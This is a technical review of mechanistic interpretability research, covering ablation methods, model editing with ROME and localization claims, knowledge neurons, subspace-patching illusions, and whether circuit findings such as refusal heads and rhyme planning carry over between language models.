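In the "John and Mary" example, zero ablation would similarly require the circuit to include whatever makes the model produce a name at all. Mean ablation over similar sentences preserves that behavior, so the circuit only needs to include what selects the right name. Two papers that disagree because one used zero ablation and the other used mean ablation may both be right, since each studied a different task.

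This argument does not cover every difference between scores. For example, averaging percentages instead of logit differences does not change what the circuit has to do. Zero ablation can also harm a model only because such activations never occurred in training, and that damage doesn't show that the task needs the missing information.

### Ablating the wrong thing

Sometimes the code doesn't remove the component researchers meant to remove. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found this error in existing code for ablating attention heads. An attention layer computes an output for each head, then multiplies all the outputs by one matrix that mixes them. The code zeroed a head-sized slice of the result after this mixing, when the slice no longer belonged to any one head.

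Suppose two heads output $a = 1$ and $b = 1$, and the matrix turns them into $(a + b,\ a - b) = (2, 0)$. The correct way to ablate the first head is to set $a$ to 0 before the mixing, which gives (1, −1). Setting the first entry to 0 after the mixing gives (0, 0), the same result as removing both heads in this example.

Huang tested both versions on a copying task. Each prompt listed four words and then repeated the first three, and the model had to supply the fourth. For each head, Huang measured how much ablation lowered the log-probability of the correct word, and used half of the examples to rank the heads. The comparison task was adding two numbers.

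| Measure | GPT-2 small | DistilGPT2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between head effects in the two versions | 0.057 | 0.001 |
| Top five heads that both versions share | 0 | 0 |
| Accuracy on copying before ablation | 99.5% | 90.0% |
| Accuracy on addition before ablation | 0% | 0% |
| Average effect of the correct version's top five heads on new examples | 0.412 | 0.586 |
| Average effect of random heads | 0.029 | 0.080 |
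| Average effect of random heads from the same layers | 0.051 | 0.054 |

GPT-2 small has 144 heads and DistilGPT2 has 72, so two unrelated lists of five heads would usually have none in common. Huang therefore learned practically nothing from the incorrect version about which heads matter. Researchers who reused the faulty code could reproduce its ranking exactly, while those who wrote new code would appear to refute it. Huang found the error in only one codebase, so it's unclear how many published results it affects.

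The table also shows why accuracy is a poor score here. GPT-2 small never added correctly, so no ablation could lower its accuracy. Judged by accuracy, no head would matter for addition, and the heads that matter for copying could wrongly appear specific to that task. On copying, the model was almost always right, so an ablation could make it much less confident without changing its answer. The log-probability could fall on both tasks even when accuracy stayed the same.

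With that score and the correct version, the top five heads had a much larger effect on new examples than random heads, including random heads from the same layers. It is less certain that they are specific to copying. In GPT-2 small, ablating them lowered the log-probability by 0.139 more on copying than on addition, and random sets of heads produced at least as large a difference in about 8 percent of draws. When Huang repeated the experiment with 500 examples per task instead of 200, the difference shrank to 0.056, and random sets matched it in about 27 percent of draws. In DistilGPT2, the difference was 0.492, and none of the 1,000 random sets matched it. Huang used only zero ablation, so some of the harm may come from the unfamiliar activations rather than the loss of what the heads compute.

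## Whether successful editing shows where something is stored

An edit can change a behavior even when the edited part of the network had nothing to do with the original behavior, so a successful edit does not by itself show where information is stored. Researchers often make this inference when they check a localization claim. They edit the proposed location, and if the behavior changes as they predicted, they conclude that the model stores the relevant information there. The inference mattered most for factual recall. After causal tracing had pointed to MLPs in the middle layers, Meng and colleagues rewrote individual facts by changing the weights of one such MLP.

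### Writing a new fact into one layer

Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats the second weight matrix $W$ of an MLP as a memory. A vector $k$ that represents the subject goes in, and a vector $Wk$ that represents what the model knows about the subject comes out. To move the Space Needle to Paris, the method takes three steps:

1. Average the MLP's internal activation at the last token of "Space Needle" over a set of short random texts that end with the name. This gives the key $k_*$.
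2. Search for an MLP output $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris" while barely changing how it continues "Space Needle is a".
3. Change $W$ so that it turns $k_*$ into $v_*$:

$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

The matrix $C$ describes how keys vary in ordinary text, and it keeps the edit from disturbing other facts. If $C$ is the identity matrix and $k_*$ is (1, 0), the edit changes only the first column of $W$, so the output for the key (0, 1) stays the same.

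These steps do not require $W$ to have contained the old fact. Step 2 finds an output that would change the answer, and step 3 makes the layer produce it.

In GPT-2 XL, the edits made the new answer more likely than the old one for nearly all the edited prompts and 96.4 percent of paraphrases. For similar subjects, which the edits should not affect, the correct answer remained more likely than the new one 75.4 percent of the time, down from 78.1 percent before editing. Meng and colleagues also edited at other layers and tokens. Edits generalized best at the last subject token in the middle layers, peaking at layer 18, close to the peak in causal tracing. The researchers took this match as confirmation that the MLPs there store the facts.

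However, they conjectured that any middle MLP could store any fact equally well. If so, a successful edit at layer 18 shows that the layer can store a fact, but not that the original fact was stored there.

### Tracing and editing the same facts

The match at layer 18 was between averages over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether it also holds for individual facts. They took 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly and applied ROME to each fact at nine layers, one layer at a time. They scored each edit by how much of the possible increase in the new answer's probability it achieved:

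$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{P_{\text{after}}(\text{new}) - P_{\text{before}}(\text{new})}{1 - P_{\text{before}}(\text{new})}$$

They compared this score with the tracing effect at the same layer. The correlation was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero at most other layers. If editing worked best where the model stores a fact, facts with a large tracing effect at layer 6 should have been the easiest to edit there. For many facts, tracing pointed to layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, but edits at layer 6 still worked.

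The choice of layer accounted for 94.7 percent of the variance in rewrite scores. The tracing effect accounted for 1.6 percent by itself, and adding it to the choice of layer raised the total by only 0.1 percentage points.

These figures make tracing look worse than they should. ROME's average score was 99 percent at layer 6 and above 96 percent at every other tested layer except the last. Most of the variance therefore probably comes from the difference between the last layer and the rest, which left little else for tracing to predict. The ROME experiment mainly shows that ROME works at almost every layer tested.

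Hase and colleagues have better evidence from other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across all these, the layer predicted 58.5 percent of the variance on average. That left much more for tracing to explain, but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. The results were about the same when they scored paraphrases or similar subjects instead, and when they used GPT-2 XL.

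Causal tracing predicted editing success best for fact forcing, in which researchers add noise to the subject's name, as in tracing, and edit the model to give the right answer anyway. With fine-tuning as the editing method, tracing added about 3 points, roughly twice as much as in the other experiments. The noise seems to be the reason, since it made little difference which answer the edit targeted or whether it raised or lowered that answer's probability. This fits the evidence that tracing maps depend on how researchers corrupt the input. Even for fact forcing, always editing the same early or middle layer worked better than choosing the layer by tracing.

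Tracing helped in choosing which token to edit, but not which layer. ROME works better on average at the last subject token, which tracing had identified, than at other tokens.

### Storage and the best point of control

Hase and colleagues suggest that tracing measures which activations carry a fact, while editing measures where changing the weights can alter the model's answer.

Hase and colleagues also propose that an edit can override a fact stored in another layer. Suppose layer 16 adds 2 to the logit for "Seattle", and no other layer affects the answer. Editing either layer 6 or layer 20 to add 5 to the logit for "Paris" would change the answer without changing what layer 16 does. As they put it, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They did not test this idea, and they note that it would be somewhat surprising, because swapping a transformer's layers usually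 greatly damages the model.

Another possibility is that tracing is wrong about where the model stores a fact. To rule this out, researchers need models in which they already know where the fact is stored. In *Storage Is Not Strategy*, Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026) inserted made-up facts through known sets of parameters. Their localization score identified the right set almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.981. But when they removed the facts, the set that stored the fact was the better place to intervene for only 17 of 36.

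This result is weaker evidence against localization than it seems. Training a small add-on to the weights gave the better result for 35 of the 36 facts. As with the layers of GPT-J, one place was the easiest to edit almost regardless of where the fact was stored. If about half of the facts had been stored in the add-on, the storage location would match the better option about half the time, no matter how accurately researchers located the facts. The best place to edit also depended on the editing method. When Qian and colleagues chose parameters separately for two related training objectives, the two sets had an overlap of only about 0.14.

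Location matters more when researchers check whether removed information can be recovered. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) taught models personal details of invented people. They divided the people into six groups and, when training on each group's details, updated only a separate 5 percent of the eligible weights. Existing methods for removing knowledge stopped the models from revealing the details but did not target the weights that stored them, and attacks could recover the details. When it targeted the correct weights, even a simple method removed the details thoroughly and resisted the attacks.

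An edit in the wrong place can therefore hide information without erasing it. Qian and colleagues scored edits by how much the model forgot minus the damage to its other abilities. That score does not measure whether the forgotten information can be recovered, which may be why the two studies seem to disagree about how useful it is to know where a fact is stored.

### The best edit at random heads

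*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) tests inference-time intervention, an earlier method for making models more truthful, on Alpaca-7B. The method uses probes to select 16 of the model's 1,024 attention heads, then steers them along differences in means. Steering the selected heads worked much better than steering 16 random ones (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ over 16 random draws).

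This is weaker evidence than it appears that the selected heads are special, because the method computes the steering vectors from the same activations it uses to select the heads. A head with an inaccurate probe may get a poor steering vector, so steering can fail there because of the vector rather than the location.

To separate the two, Wang and Veitch searched for the best possible edit at each set of heads. They trained the edit on pairs of true and false answers, so that it raised the probability of the true answer relative to the false one. At each layer, the edit added this vector to the residual stream:

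$$(a \cdot o)\sum_{h \in H} W_h b_h$$

Here $H$ is the chosen set of heads, $o$ contains the outputs of all heads in the layer, and $W_h$ converts the output of head $h$ into a contribution to the residual stream. Training determines $a$ and the vectors $b_h$.

With this method, editing the 16 selected heads worked about as well as editing all the heads. In many cases, editing 16 random heads did too. The researchers then edited 24 random heads one at a time, and five of these single-head edits also matched the full edit. None of those five heads had high probe accuracy.

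An edit at one random head can still use information about truthfulness from other heads in the layer, because the formula limits only $b_h$ to the chosen heads, while $a$ can draw on every head. The location also made some difference, since edits at 19 of the 24 single heads did not match the full edit. The experiment refutes the idea that a successful edit identifies the one place that controls truthfulness, but it does not show that all locations work equally well.

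The probe-selected heads kept a small advantage on multiple-choice questions, which are scored by the probabilities the model gives to fixed answers. A team that used only this score could still report that the heads are special, while a team that judged the replies the model generated would find no difference.

### Knowledge neurons and grammar

Dai and colleagues (2022) made a more specific claim than ROME's, that each fact depends on two to five MLP neurons. They scored neurons by how strongly each one affected the answer's probability, and showed that setting the highest-scoring neurons to zero lowered that probability. They found these "knowledge neurons" mostly in the topmost layers of BERT, whereas Meng and colleagues placed facts in the middle layers of GPT models. Both teams cited successful edits as evidence for these locations.

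Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the same search to grammar. In BERT, they found one neuron for "this" and "that" and another for "these" and "those". The search found the plural neuron for every noun they paired with "these" or "those". Setting that neuron to zero made plural words such as "both" and "several" less likely, including words they had not used in the search.

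By the original reasoning, these neurons would store the grammatical rule. Niu and colleagues think they instead reflect which words tend to occur together. Setting the plural neuron to zero also made "scattered" less likely. That word is more common with plural nouns, but grammar doesn't require one, as in "scattered rioting." The edits were also weak, reversing at most 5.2 percent of the model's choices between a correct and an incorrect form. Niu and colleagues cite tests on facts in which edits to knowledge neurons succeeded between 1.7 and 47.9 percent of the time.

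The search adjusts its threshold until it returns between two and five neurons, so it would probably return that few even if the information were widely spread. The small number of neurons is therefore not evidence that the information is concentrated in them.

ROME's edits are far more reliable, but they are narrow. After Niu and colleagues changed Canada's capital to Rome in GPT-2 XL, the model completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but still continued "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada". After another edit, it recommended a lawyer for a toothache but a dentist for tooth pain.

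Niu and colleagues conclude that MLPs store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge. This is partly a dispute about the word "knowledge". Meng and colleagues had already said that ROME's edits work in one direction and that the reverse needs a second edit. An MLP could store a one-way association between words even if nobody would call that knowing a fact. The grammar result matters more for localization, because the search for knowledge neurons also produces neat results for things that are not facts.

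### Patching along a dormant direction

Patching a single direction can mislead in a more specific way. Take an activation with two entries. The first depends on the prompt, but nothing later in the model reads it. Later layers do read the second, but it is always 0. The activation is (2, 0) on prompt A and (−2, 0) on prompt B. Now patch from A into B:

| What the patch copies from A | Patched activation | What later layers read |
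|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−2, 0) | 0 |
| The whole activation | (2, 0) | 0 |
| The first entry | (2, 0) | 0 |
| The second entry | (−2, 0) | 0 |
| The part along the direction (1, 1) | (0, 2) | 2 |

Only the last patch has an effect. The two activations differ along (1, 1) because their first entries differ, and the patch makes up the difference along that direction by moving both entries by the same amount. The difference in the first entry has no effect on the model's output, but the change to the second entry creates a signal that doesn't normally occur in the model.

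Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this an interpretability illusion and report a real case in GPT-2 small. They used pairs of "John and Mary" prompts that differed only in which name came first. With distributed alignment search, which trains a direction to maximize the effect of patching, they found one direction in the layer 8 MLP and another in the residual stream after that layer. The table shows how much each patch lowered the logit difference. A drop of more than 100 percent means that the model on average prefers the wrong name.

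| What the patch copies | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The part of that direction that later components read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The residual stream direction passes both checks. In the MLP, copying the whole activation does not help at all, and the trained direction loses most of its effect when the part that has no effect on later components by itself is removed. At least 2,304 dimensions of the MLP's activation have no such effect by themselves, because the MLP converts 3,072 internal entries into an output with only 768.

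Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern for factual recall and used it to explain why ROME works in so many layers. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, they could closely approximate ROME's edits by intervening on one direction in the MLP. When they removed the part of that direction that has no effect on later components, the rewrite scores fell below 0.001. An edit like this can use a dormant pathway, whether or not the layer stored the fact. But the approximation was best in layers above the one where Meng and colleagues found that edits generalize best, so it may explain less about edits to that layer.

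In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to the word "illusion". They accept that such directions are common, but attribute them to how networks represent information. They argue that activations usually vary in directions that the next component ignores, and that a direction describing this variation can still be a real part of the computation.

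Wu and colleagues support this with a small network that Makelov and colleagues had used as an example. For an input $x$, its three hidden entries are $(x, 0, x)$, and its output is twice the second entry plus the third, which equals $x$. When Wu and colleagues patched the third entry from an input of 5 into an input of 1, the output became 5. When they kept only the part of that direction that affects the output, the output became 1.8. By this test, the third entry's direction would be an illusion, even though it clearly carries the signal.

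Their calculation uses a shortened direction, whereas Makelov and colleagues define patching with directions of length 1. After rescaling to length 1, the reduced direction restores the full output of 5. But the reduced form of (1, 1, 0), a direction Makelov and colleagues consider illusory, also restores the full output. The test therefore doesn't distinguish between the two directions in this network, though it works in the two-entry example, where the real signal does not pass through the activation.

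Wu and colleagues also criticize the evidence from real models. They regard the MLP patch as a failure to find anything, because it changed the model's answer in only 4.2 percent of cases. For factual recall, they object that Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same pair of facts, so it may only have learned to produce one answer. Makelov and colleagues defend the 46.7 percent result in the name task by arguing that several components contribute to the answer, and three with an effect this large would reverse it.

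Researchers still disagree about how to describe the MLP. In the two-entry example, patching along (1, −1) changes what later layers read by −2, the opposite of patching along (1, 1). So we could say either that both directions carry the signal and normally cancel out, or that one entry is ignored and the other is dormant. Both descriptions fit every number in the table. Makelov and colleagues prefer the second for real models, partly because they could find such directions even after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. They acknowledge that this preference assumes components such as MLPs and attention heads are natural units.

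The two teams disagree much less about location. When Wu and colleagues repeated the name experiment, patching the residual stream changed the answer about 70 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the MLP. They too concluded that the MLP carries hardly any information about name order. A successful patch can create a signal where it is applied, and neither team thinks the MLP supplies much of the signal in normal use.

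### When an edit is evidence about location

A successful edit is stronger evidence of where something is stored if comparable edits elsewhere are less effective. In Wang and Veitch's single-head experiment, about one in five randomly chosen heads passed the test. A team that tested only one of the passing heads would have had an impressive result and no way to know how common it was.

The size of the edit matters too. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) compares edits that remove hazardous knowledge from selected components with the same intervention on random sets of equal size. With small and medium-sized sets, editing the selected components generally lowered accuracy on the hazardous questions much more than editing random ones. As the sets grew, random ones were more likely to include relevant components, and in several cases the gap narrowed. Comparing against random sets gives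 better evidence than a successful edit alone, but an intervention designed for the selected components may not be the best one for the random sets. Optimizing the edit separately for each set, as Wang and Veitch did, would be fairer.

The effect should also be specific to the behavior. In one experiment in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026), deleting selected components lowered accuracy on the target knowledge from 0.90 to between 0.66 and 0.70 before it began to damage knowledge of related facts about films. Deleting random components was less specific, clearly in one run of the method but only slightly in another. This is some evidence that the selected components stored the target knowledge, but the effect was weak and varied between runs, so it is unclear how much of the knowledge they stored.

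Resistance to recovery also needs to be compared with the results of random edits. *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* reports another experiment, in which attacks failed to restore knowledge removed by editing features chosen for their connection to a concept. But several models with edits to randomly chosen features also resisted the attacks, even though those edits had removed less knowledge. The resistance may therefore have come from the type of edit rather than from which features were edited.

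## Whether findings carry over from one model to another

Two studies of the same behavior can locate it in different places because they studied different networks. Models can differ in size, architecture, training data, the random seed that set their starting weights, post-training (the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant), and the chat template around each prompt. Model families usually differ in most of these ways at once, so comparing them can show that a result fails to carry over, but rarely why.

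### What two networks can share

The smallest of these differences is the random seed. All the heads in a layer add their outputs to the same stream, so swapping two heads along with their weights leaves the model unchanged. A head's number in one network therefore means nothing in a network trained from another seed. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five respects in which two networks can still share a mechanism:

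- function: components in both networks do the same job
- development: they form at a similar point in training
- position: they are in the same layer, or equally far through the model
- relation: they work with the same kinds of other components
- configuration: they occupy the same region of weight space or activation space.

In Trott's view, only a shared function is strictly necessary, but the other four criteria strengthen the case that two mechanisms are the same. Induction heads, which continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, meet four of the five criteria. They occur in models of many sizes, form at similar times, work with heads that attend to the previous token, and tend to be at similar relative depths.

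Trott's test case was heads that attend to the previous token. A head's score on a sentence is the average share of its attention that goes from each token, starting with the second, to the token just before it. Trott computed this score at 16 points in training for four Pythia models of 14 to 410 million parameters, with nine seeds each. Strong previous-token heads appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens, in models of every size. They formed slightly earlier in larger models and reached higher scores. The layers where they formed were less consistent. In the smallest model, the strongest heads formed in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed.

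Trott concludes that these heads are consistent in when they form but not in where. That contrast depends partly on the scales used for time and position. The estimated onset ranged from 512 to 2,000 steps, a factor of four, while the layers in the smallest model differed by one. The training curves had an average correlation of 0.95 even between models of different sizes, but any two curves that stay flat and then rise at about the same time will correlate strongly. The results on position also changed when Trott used another score, while those on timing did not. Even so, two teams could study the same architecture, trained on the same data, and correctly report different layers. Trott measured only where the heads attend and did not test whether they serve the same function.

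### Factual recall in four model families

*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* compares 17 models from the GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek families. The researchers ran causal tracing on 100 facts that each model completed correctly. At the last subject token, restoring early MLPs helped most in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B, while restoring early attention helped most in Qwen-2.5-1.5B and a DeepSeek model built on it.

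A second test contradicted this. The researchers used Meng and colleagues' method of restoring an activation while holding either attention or the MLP at its corrupted value, and they held each one in the layers where its effect was most concentrated. The table shows how much of the restoration's benefit this removed.

| Model | Where restoration pointed | Benefit lost by holding attention | Benefit lost by holding MLPs |
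|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Early MLPs | 31% | 70% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | Early MLPs | 11% | 89% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Early attention | 8% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Early attention | None | 84% |

By this test, MLPs matter most in all four models. The researchers attribute this result to the test itself, arguing that information can flow around a blocked attention layer. But the two results are compatible if early attention supplies information that the MLPs need. In that case, restoring attention would help, and holding the MLPs at their corrupted values would cancel the benefit. Holding attention at its corrupted value would have little effect once the restored information was already in the residual stream.

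The researchers then blocked attention or MLP outputs at the last subject token, five layers at a time. Much as Geva and colleagues did, they counted how many of the model's top 50 tokens were related to the subject. The count fell substantially when they blocked early MLPs in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B, and when they blocked early attention in the Qwen and DeepSeek models. This is good evidence that early attention matters in the Qwen-based models. It does not show that the previous test was faulty, because the researchers changed both the intervention and the score. A model can lose many words related to a subject and still give the right answer.

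The split between families is also less clear across all 17 models. Restoring early attention helped in GPT-2 Large too. In LLaMA-3.2-3B, knocking out early attention caused the damage, as in Qwen. Across the Qwen family, restoration implicated both attention and MLPs.

To explain the split, the researchers first tested whether it came from subjects of several tokens, whose parts attention has to combine. It remained when every subject was a single token. They then compared seven models by architecture and found a counterexample to most explanations:

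- MLP width: LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-14B have similar widths (14,336 and 13,824) but different recall sites.
- Number of attention heads: the Qwen models have both the fewest heads in the comparison (336) and the most (1,920).
- Type of attention: LLaMA and Qwen both use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share some of their computations.

Vocabulary size separates the two groups, since every Qwen-based model has a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens and the others have at most 128,256. The researchers doubt that it is the cause, because LLaMA's vocabulary is much closer in size to Qwen's than to GPT-2's. The comparison cannot show whether vocabulary size is the cause, because the seven models come from only three lineages, so anything all the Qwen-based models share, including their training data, would separate the groups equally well.

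The DeepSeek models help separate the effect of post-training from the effects of other differences between models. Their developers trained Qwen or LLaMA models further on the outputs of a larger model. In the restoration test, the resulting models generally kept the pattern of the model they started from, so this kind of training seems to leave the recall site mostly where it was.

### Whether the diffusion models disagree

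Two of the four models in which Park and Jo found an early MLP site are masked diffusion models, which start from a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps. Park and Jo paired each with a model that writes from left to right. The pair of Qwen2.5 and the diffusion model Dream is especially informative because Dream's developers started from Qwen2.5's weights and trained the model to fill in blanks, so the two differ mainly in that training. In the other main pair, the diffusion model LLaDA matches Llama 3 in size and depth, but its developers trained it from scratch.

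Besides the early MLP site, Qwen and Dream had a smaller contribution from early attention. So both papers found that attention and MLPs are active early in Qwen, and disagree about which contributes more. Their procedures differ in several ways:

| | *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* | Park and Jo |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 models | 0.5B to 14B, with 1.5B as the main example | 7B, after chat training |
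| Facts | 100 from the CounterFact dataset | Those the model knew from a separate set of 1,209 |
| Noise | Three standard deviations | Three standard deviations |
| Restoration | Score defined for one layer | Ten consecutive layers together |
| Knockout in Qwen | Attention and MLPs | None |

If the first study did restore single layers, that alone could reverse the ranking of attention and MLPs. It found that attention's effect in the Qwen-based models was concentrated in one early layer. If that attention layer contributes 5 and ten neighboring MLPs contribute 1 each, restoring one layer at a time gives attention a peak of 5 and MLPs a peak of 1. Restoring ten layers together gives attention 5 and MLPs 10. Neither study tested both methods on the same Qwen model, so this explanation is a conjecture. The results show that early attention plays a larger part in Qwen than in most of the GPT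 and LLaMA models, but they are not firm evidence that Qwen stores facts in attention instead of MLPs.

The effect appeared in the same location in the diffusion models as in the autoregressive models, but it was weaker. Park and Jo compared each pair of models on facts that both predicted with similar confidence. The peak in LLaDA was 18 to 57 percent as high as in Llama 3, and the peak in Dream was 41 to 72 percent as high as in Qwen. Park and Jo infer that recall is more spread out in diffusion models.

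Edits at a shared location were not equally successful either. In LLaDA, editing worked for 92 percent of one-token answers, but for four-token answers in another dataset, it produced the complete answer only 26.5 percent of the time. Park and Jo had optimized each edit with the whole answer blank, but the model has to continue from partly filled answers. Including partly filled answers in the optimization restored much of the lost performance.

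### One expert or a pair

Mixture-of-experts models divide each MLP into many smaller ones, called experts, and a router sends each token through a few of them. A study can therefore locate factual recall in a layer without identifying which experts are responsible. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* examines this question in Qwen3-30B, which uses 8 of 128 experts per layer for each token, and Mixtral, which uses 2 of 8.

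The researchers added noise to the subject and restored expert outputs at the last token of the prompt. They measured the logit difference between the right answer and one wrong answer. They used 128 facts to choose the layer and expert, then tested that choice on 128 others.

| | Qwen3-30B | Mixtral |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen layer | 44 of 48 | 19 of 32 |
| Gain from restoring the whole layer's expert output | 0.90 | 0.46 |
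| Gain from restoring the chosen expert | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| Chosen expert compared with other active experts in the layer | 0.40 better | 0.18 worse |

In Qwen3, one expert accounted for about half of the layer's effect. Restoring its output from a different fact did not help, so the output carried information specific to the original fact. In Mixtral, no such expert emerged, but restoring the pair of experts the router had chosen worked better by an average of 0.30 than restoring random pairs.

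The selection rule may have contributed to this contrast. A candidate expert had to be active on at least half of the facts used for selection. If a router used all experts equally, each would be active on 6 percent of facts in Qwen3 and 25 percent in Mixtral. The threshold was therefore eight times the average rate in Qwen3 but only twice the average in Mixtral, so an expert had to be much more unusual to qualify in Qwen3. The two models also differ in training, tokenizer and the facts that passed the researchers' filters, and the researchers treat them as separate case studies.

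These results provide little evidence about the dispute over early MLPs and early attention. That dispute concerns the last token of the subject, but the experts were restored at the end of the prompt, just before the model answers.

### Refusal heads at different depths

A direction can carry over between models even when the heads that produce it are not in corresponding positions. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared refusals of harmful requests with refusals of questions the model cannot answer, such as one about a fictional person's phone number. They built 213 sets of four closely matched prompts, each containing a harmful request, an unanswerable question, and an answerable version of each. They tested Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B as released, and again after training all three in the same way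 to give both kinds of refusal.

In all six models, the directions for safety refusals and knowledge refusals had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most alike. Probes also transferred better from safety refusals to knowledge refusals (80 to 86 percent accuracy) than in the other direction (58 to 63 percent). Some of the agreement between models may come from the prompts, because the researchers kept only prompt sets on which all six models refused and answered as intended. But two newer models that weren't used to select the prompts gave similar results.

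The researchers then looked for the attention heads whose outputs aligned best with the direction common to both kinds of refusal. In the retrained Llama and Qwen models, the top five heads were in the last fifth of the layers. In Gemma, they were spread between 12 and 60 percent of the way through the layers. In all three models, ablating the top heads weakened the common direction more than ablating random heads did.

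A team that studied only Llama would have reported late refusal heads, and one that studied only Gemma would have reported mostly early and middle ones. The shared retraining makes post-training a less likely explanation for this difference, though it could not erase the effects of each developer's earlier training. The study had only one model per family, so the difference could still come from architecture, training data or the seed. The score may also exaggerate the difference, because it favors heads with large outputs as well as well-aligned ones, and output size can vary with depth. Chat templates differ between families too. Son and colleagues kept the template constant within each model, but they read the activations at the last prompt token, which is part of the template.

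The researchers measured how much the heads contribute to a direction but did not test whether ablating them stops refusals, so these results don't show that the same heads determine whether the model refuses.

### The poetry-planning result

Findings about closed models are the hardest to check in other models. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a closed model from Anthropic, plans its rhymes. In one example, the first line is "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and the model ends the second with "rabbit". Planning here means that the model chooses the rhyme first and writes the line toward it, rather than choosing the rhyme only when it reaches the last word.

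The researchers used a cross-layer transcoder, a separately trained network that, like a sparse autoencoder, breaks a model's computation into features, in this case 30 million. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the newline before the second line. The researchers suppressed these features and injected one for "green", at one token position at a time. The last word changed only when they intervened at the newline. In 25 other poems, injecting a new word at the planning position made the line end in that word 70 percent of the time. The researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined.

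Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tested how far this holds in four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, using six public transcoders in seven combinations. All seven reproduced the shape of the original curve, in which intervening had an effect at one position and practically none elsewhere. But that position was the last token of the prompt in six combinations and the token before it in the other, never the newline. The injected word became likely enough to change the text in only two combinations, with probabilities of 0.48 and 0.85.

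The single peak is weak evidence of planning. The prompts ended just before the rhyming word, so an intervention at the last token acts directly on that word. Random features also had their largest effects at the last token, though these were far smaller. The features for planned words did not reappear. In the two combinations with strong effects, features pointing to the coming rhyme were no more common at the newline than in the middle of a line. In the rest, they were at most marginally more common at the newline.

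Prompts that end just before the rhyme also leave the model nothing to plan. Jacopin therefore ended the prompt at the newline, intervened there and had the models write the whole line. With one of the Gemma 2 2B transcoders, the injected word "around" became the first word in 703 of 720 lines, as in "Around the beach he soon found out." The intervention had little effect on the rhyme. The number of lines with the new rhyme rose from 21 to 38, but many of these repeated the injected word. Among lines in which that word had not already appeared before the end, the number fell from 20 to 4.

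All these tests depend on finding the right features, so Jacopin also patched activations without a transcoder. This test used two poems that differed only in the last word of the third line, which set the rhyme. Jacopin copied all the activations at the newline, in every layer of Gemma 2 2B, from one poem into the other. The model then produced the source poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the patch. The activations at the newline differed between the poems, so they contained information about the rhyme that the model barely used. But the original rhyming word was still in the text, and later tokens could attend to it. The result shows that this model does not depend on the newline for its rhyme, though it may still choose a rhyme before the last word.

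Several obstacles prevented an exact repeat:

- The model and its transcoder are not public.
- The original paper gave no steering strength. In Jacopin's tests, the best strength ranged from 1 to 25.
- It gave no baseline probabilities, and its figures were interactive, with no numbers to compare.
- Lindsey and colleagues found features by tracing back from a finished line. No tool for this existed for the public transcoders, so Jacopin searched for features that promote particular words, which favors features that act just before a word appears.

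The size of the effect depends heavily on which feature is injected. In one Qwen model, injecting one feature raised the word's probability to 3.5 times its baseline, while injecting another for the same rhyme raised it to 33,860 times, which was still only 0.009. The features that Jacopin suppressed were also inactive at the position where the intervention worked, so suppressing them did not remove a plan, which was the purpose of suppression in Claude. Jacopin therefore describes the planning site as "not recovered" and does not claim to have refuted the original.

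Size is the most obvious possible cause of a real difference between models, since Jacopin estimates that Claude 3.5 Haiku is a hundred to a thousand times the size of the open models. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) found that planning increased with size in Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Models that planned to write a word like "accountant" had features for that word that made them write "an" instead of "a" before it. But when writing couplets, even the larger models seldom planned far ahead.

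*Where's the Plan?* (2026) tested both whether probes could predict a coming rhyme from the newline and whether models used the information there. Probes predicted the rhyme better from the newline than from the first word of the new line, and in Gemma 3 this advantage grew from 0.11 in the 1-billion-parameter model to 0.38 in the 27-billion-parameter model. But patching showed that only the largest Gemma relied on the newline, while all the other models tested kept using the rhyming word, even when probes could predict the rhyme from the newline. In the largest Gemma, control of the rhyme passed from the rhyming word to the newline at around layer 30, and five attention heads carried about 90 percent of the effect.

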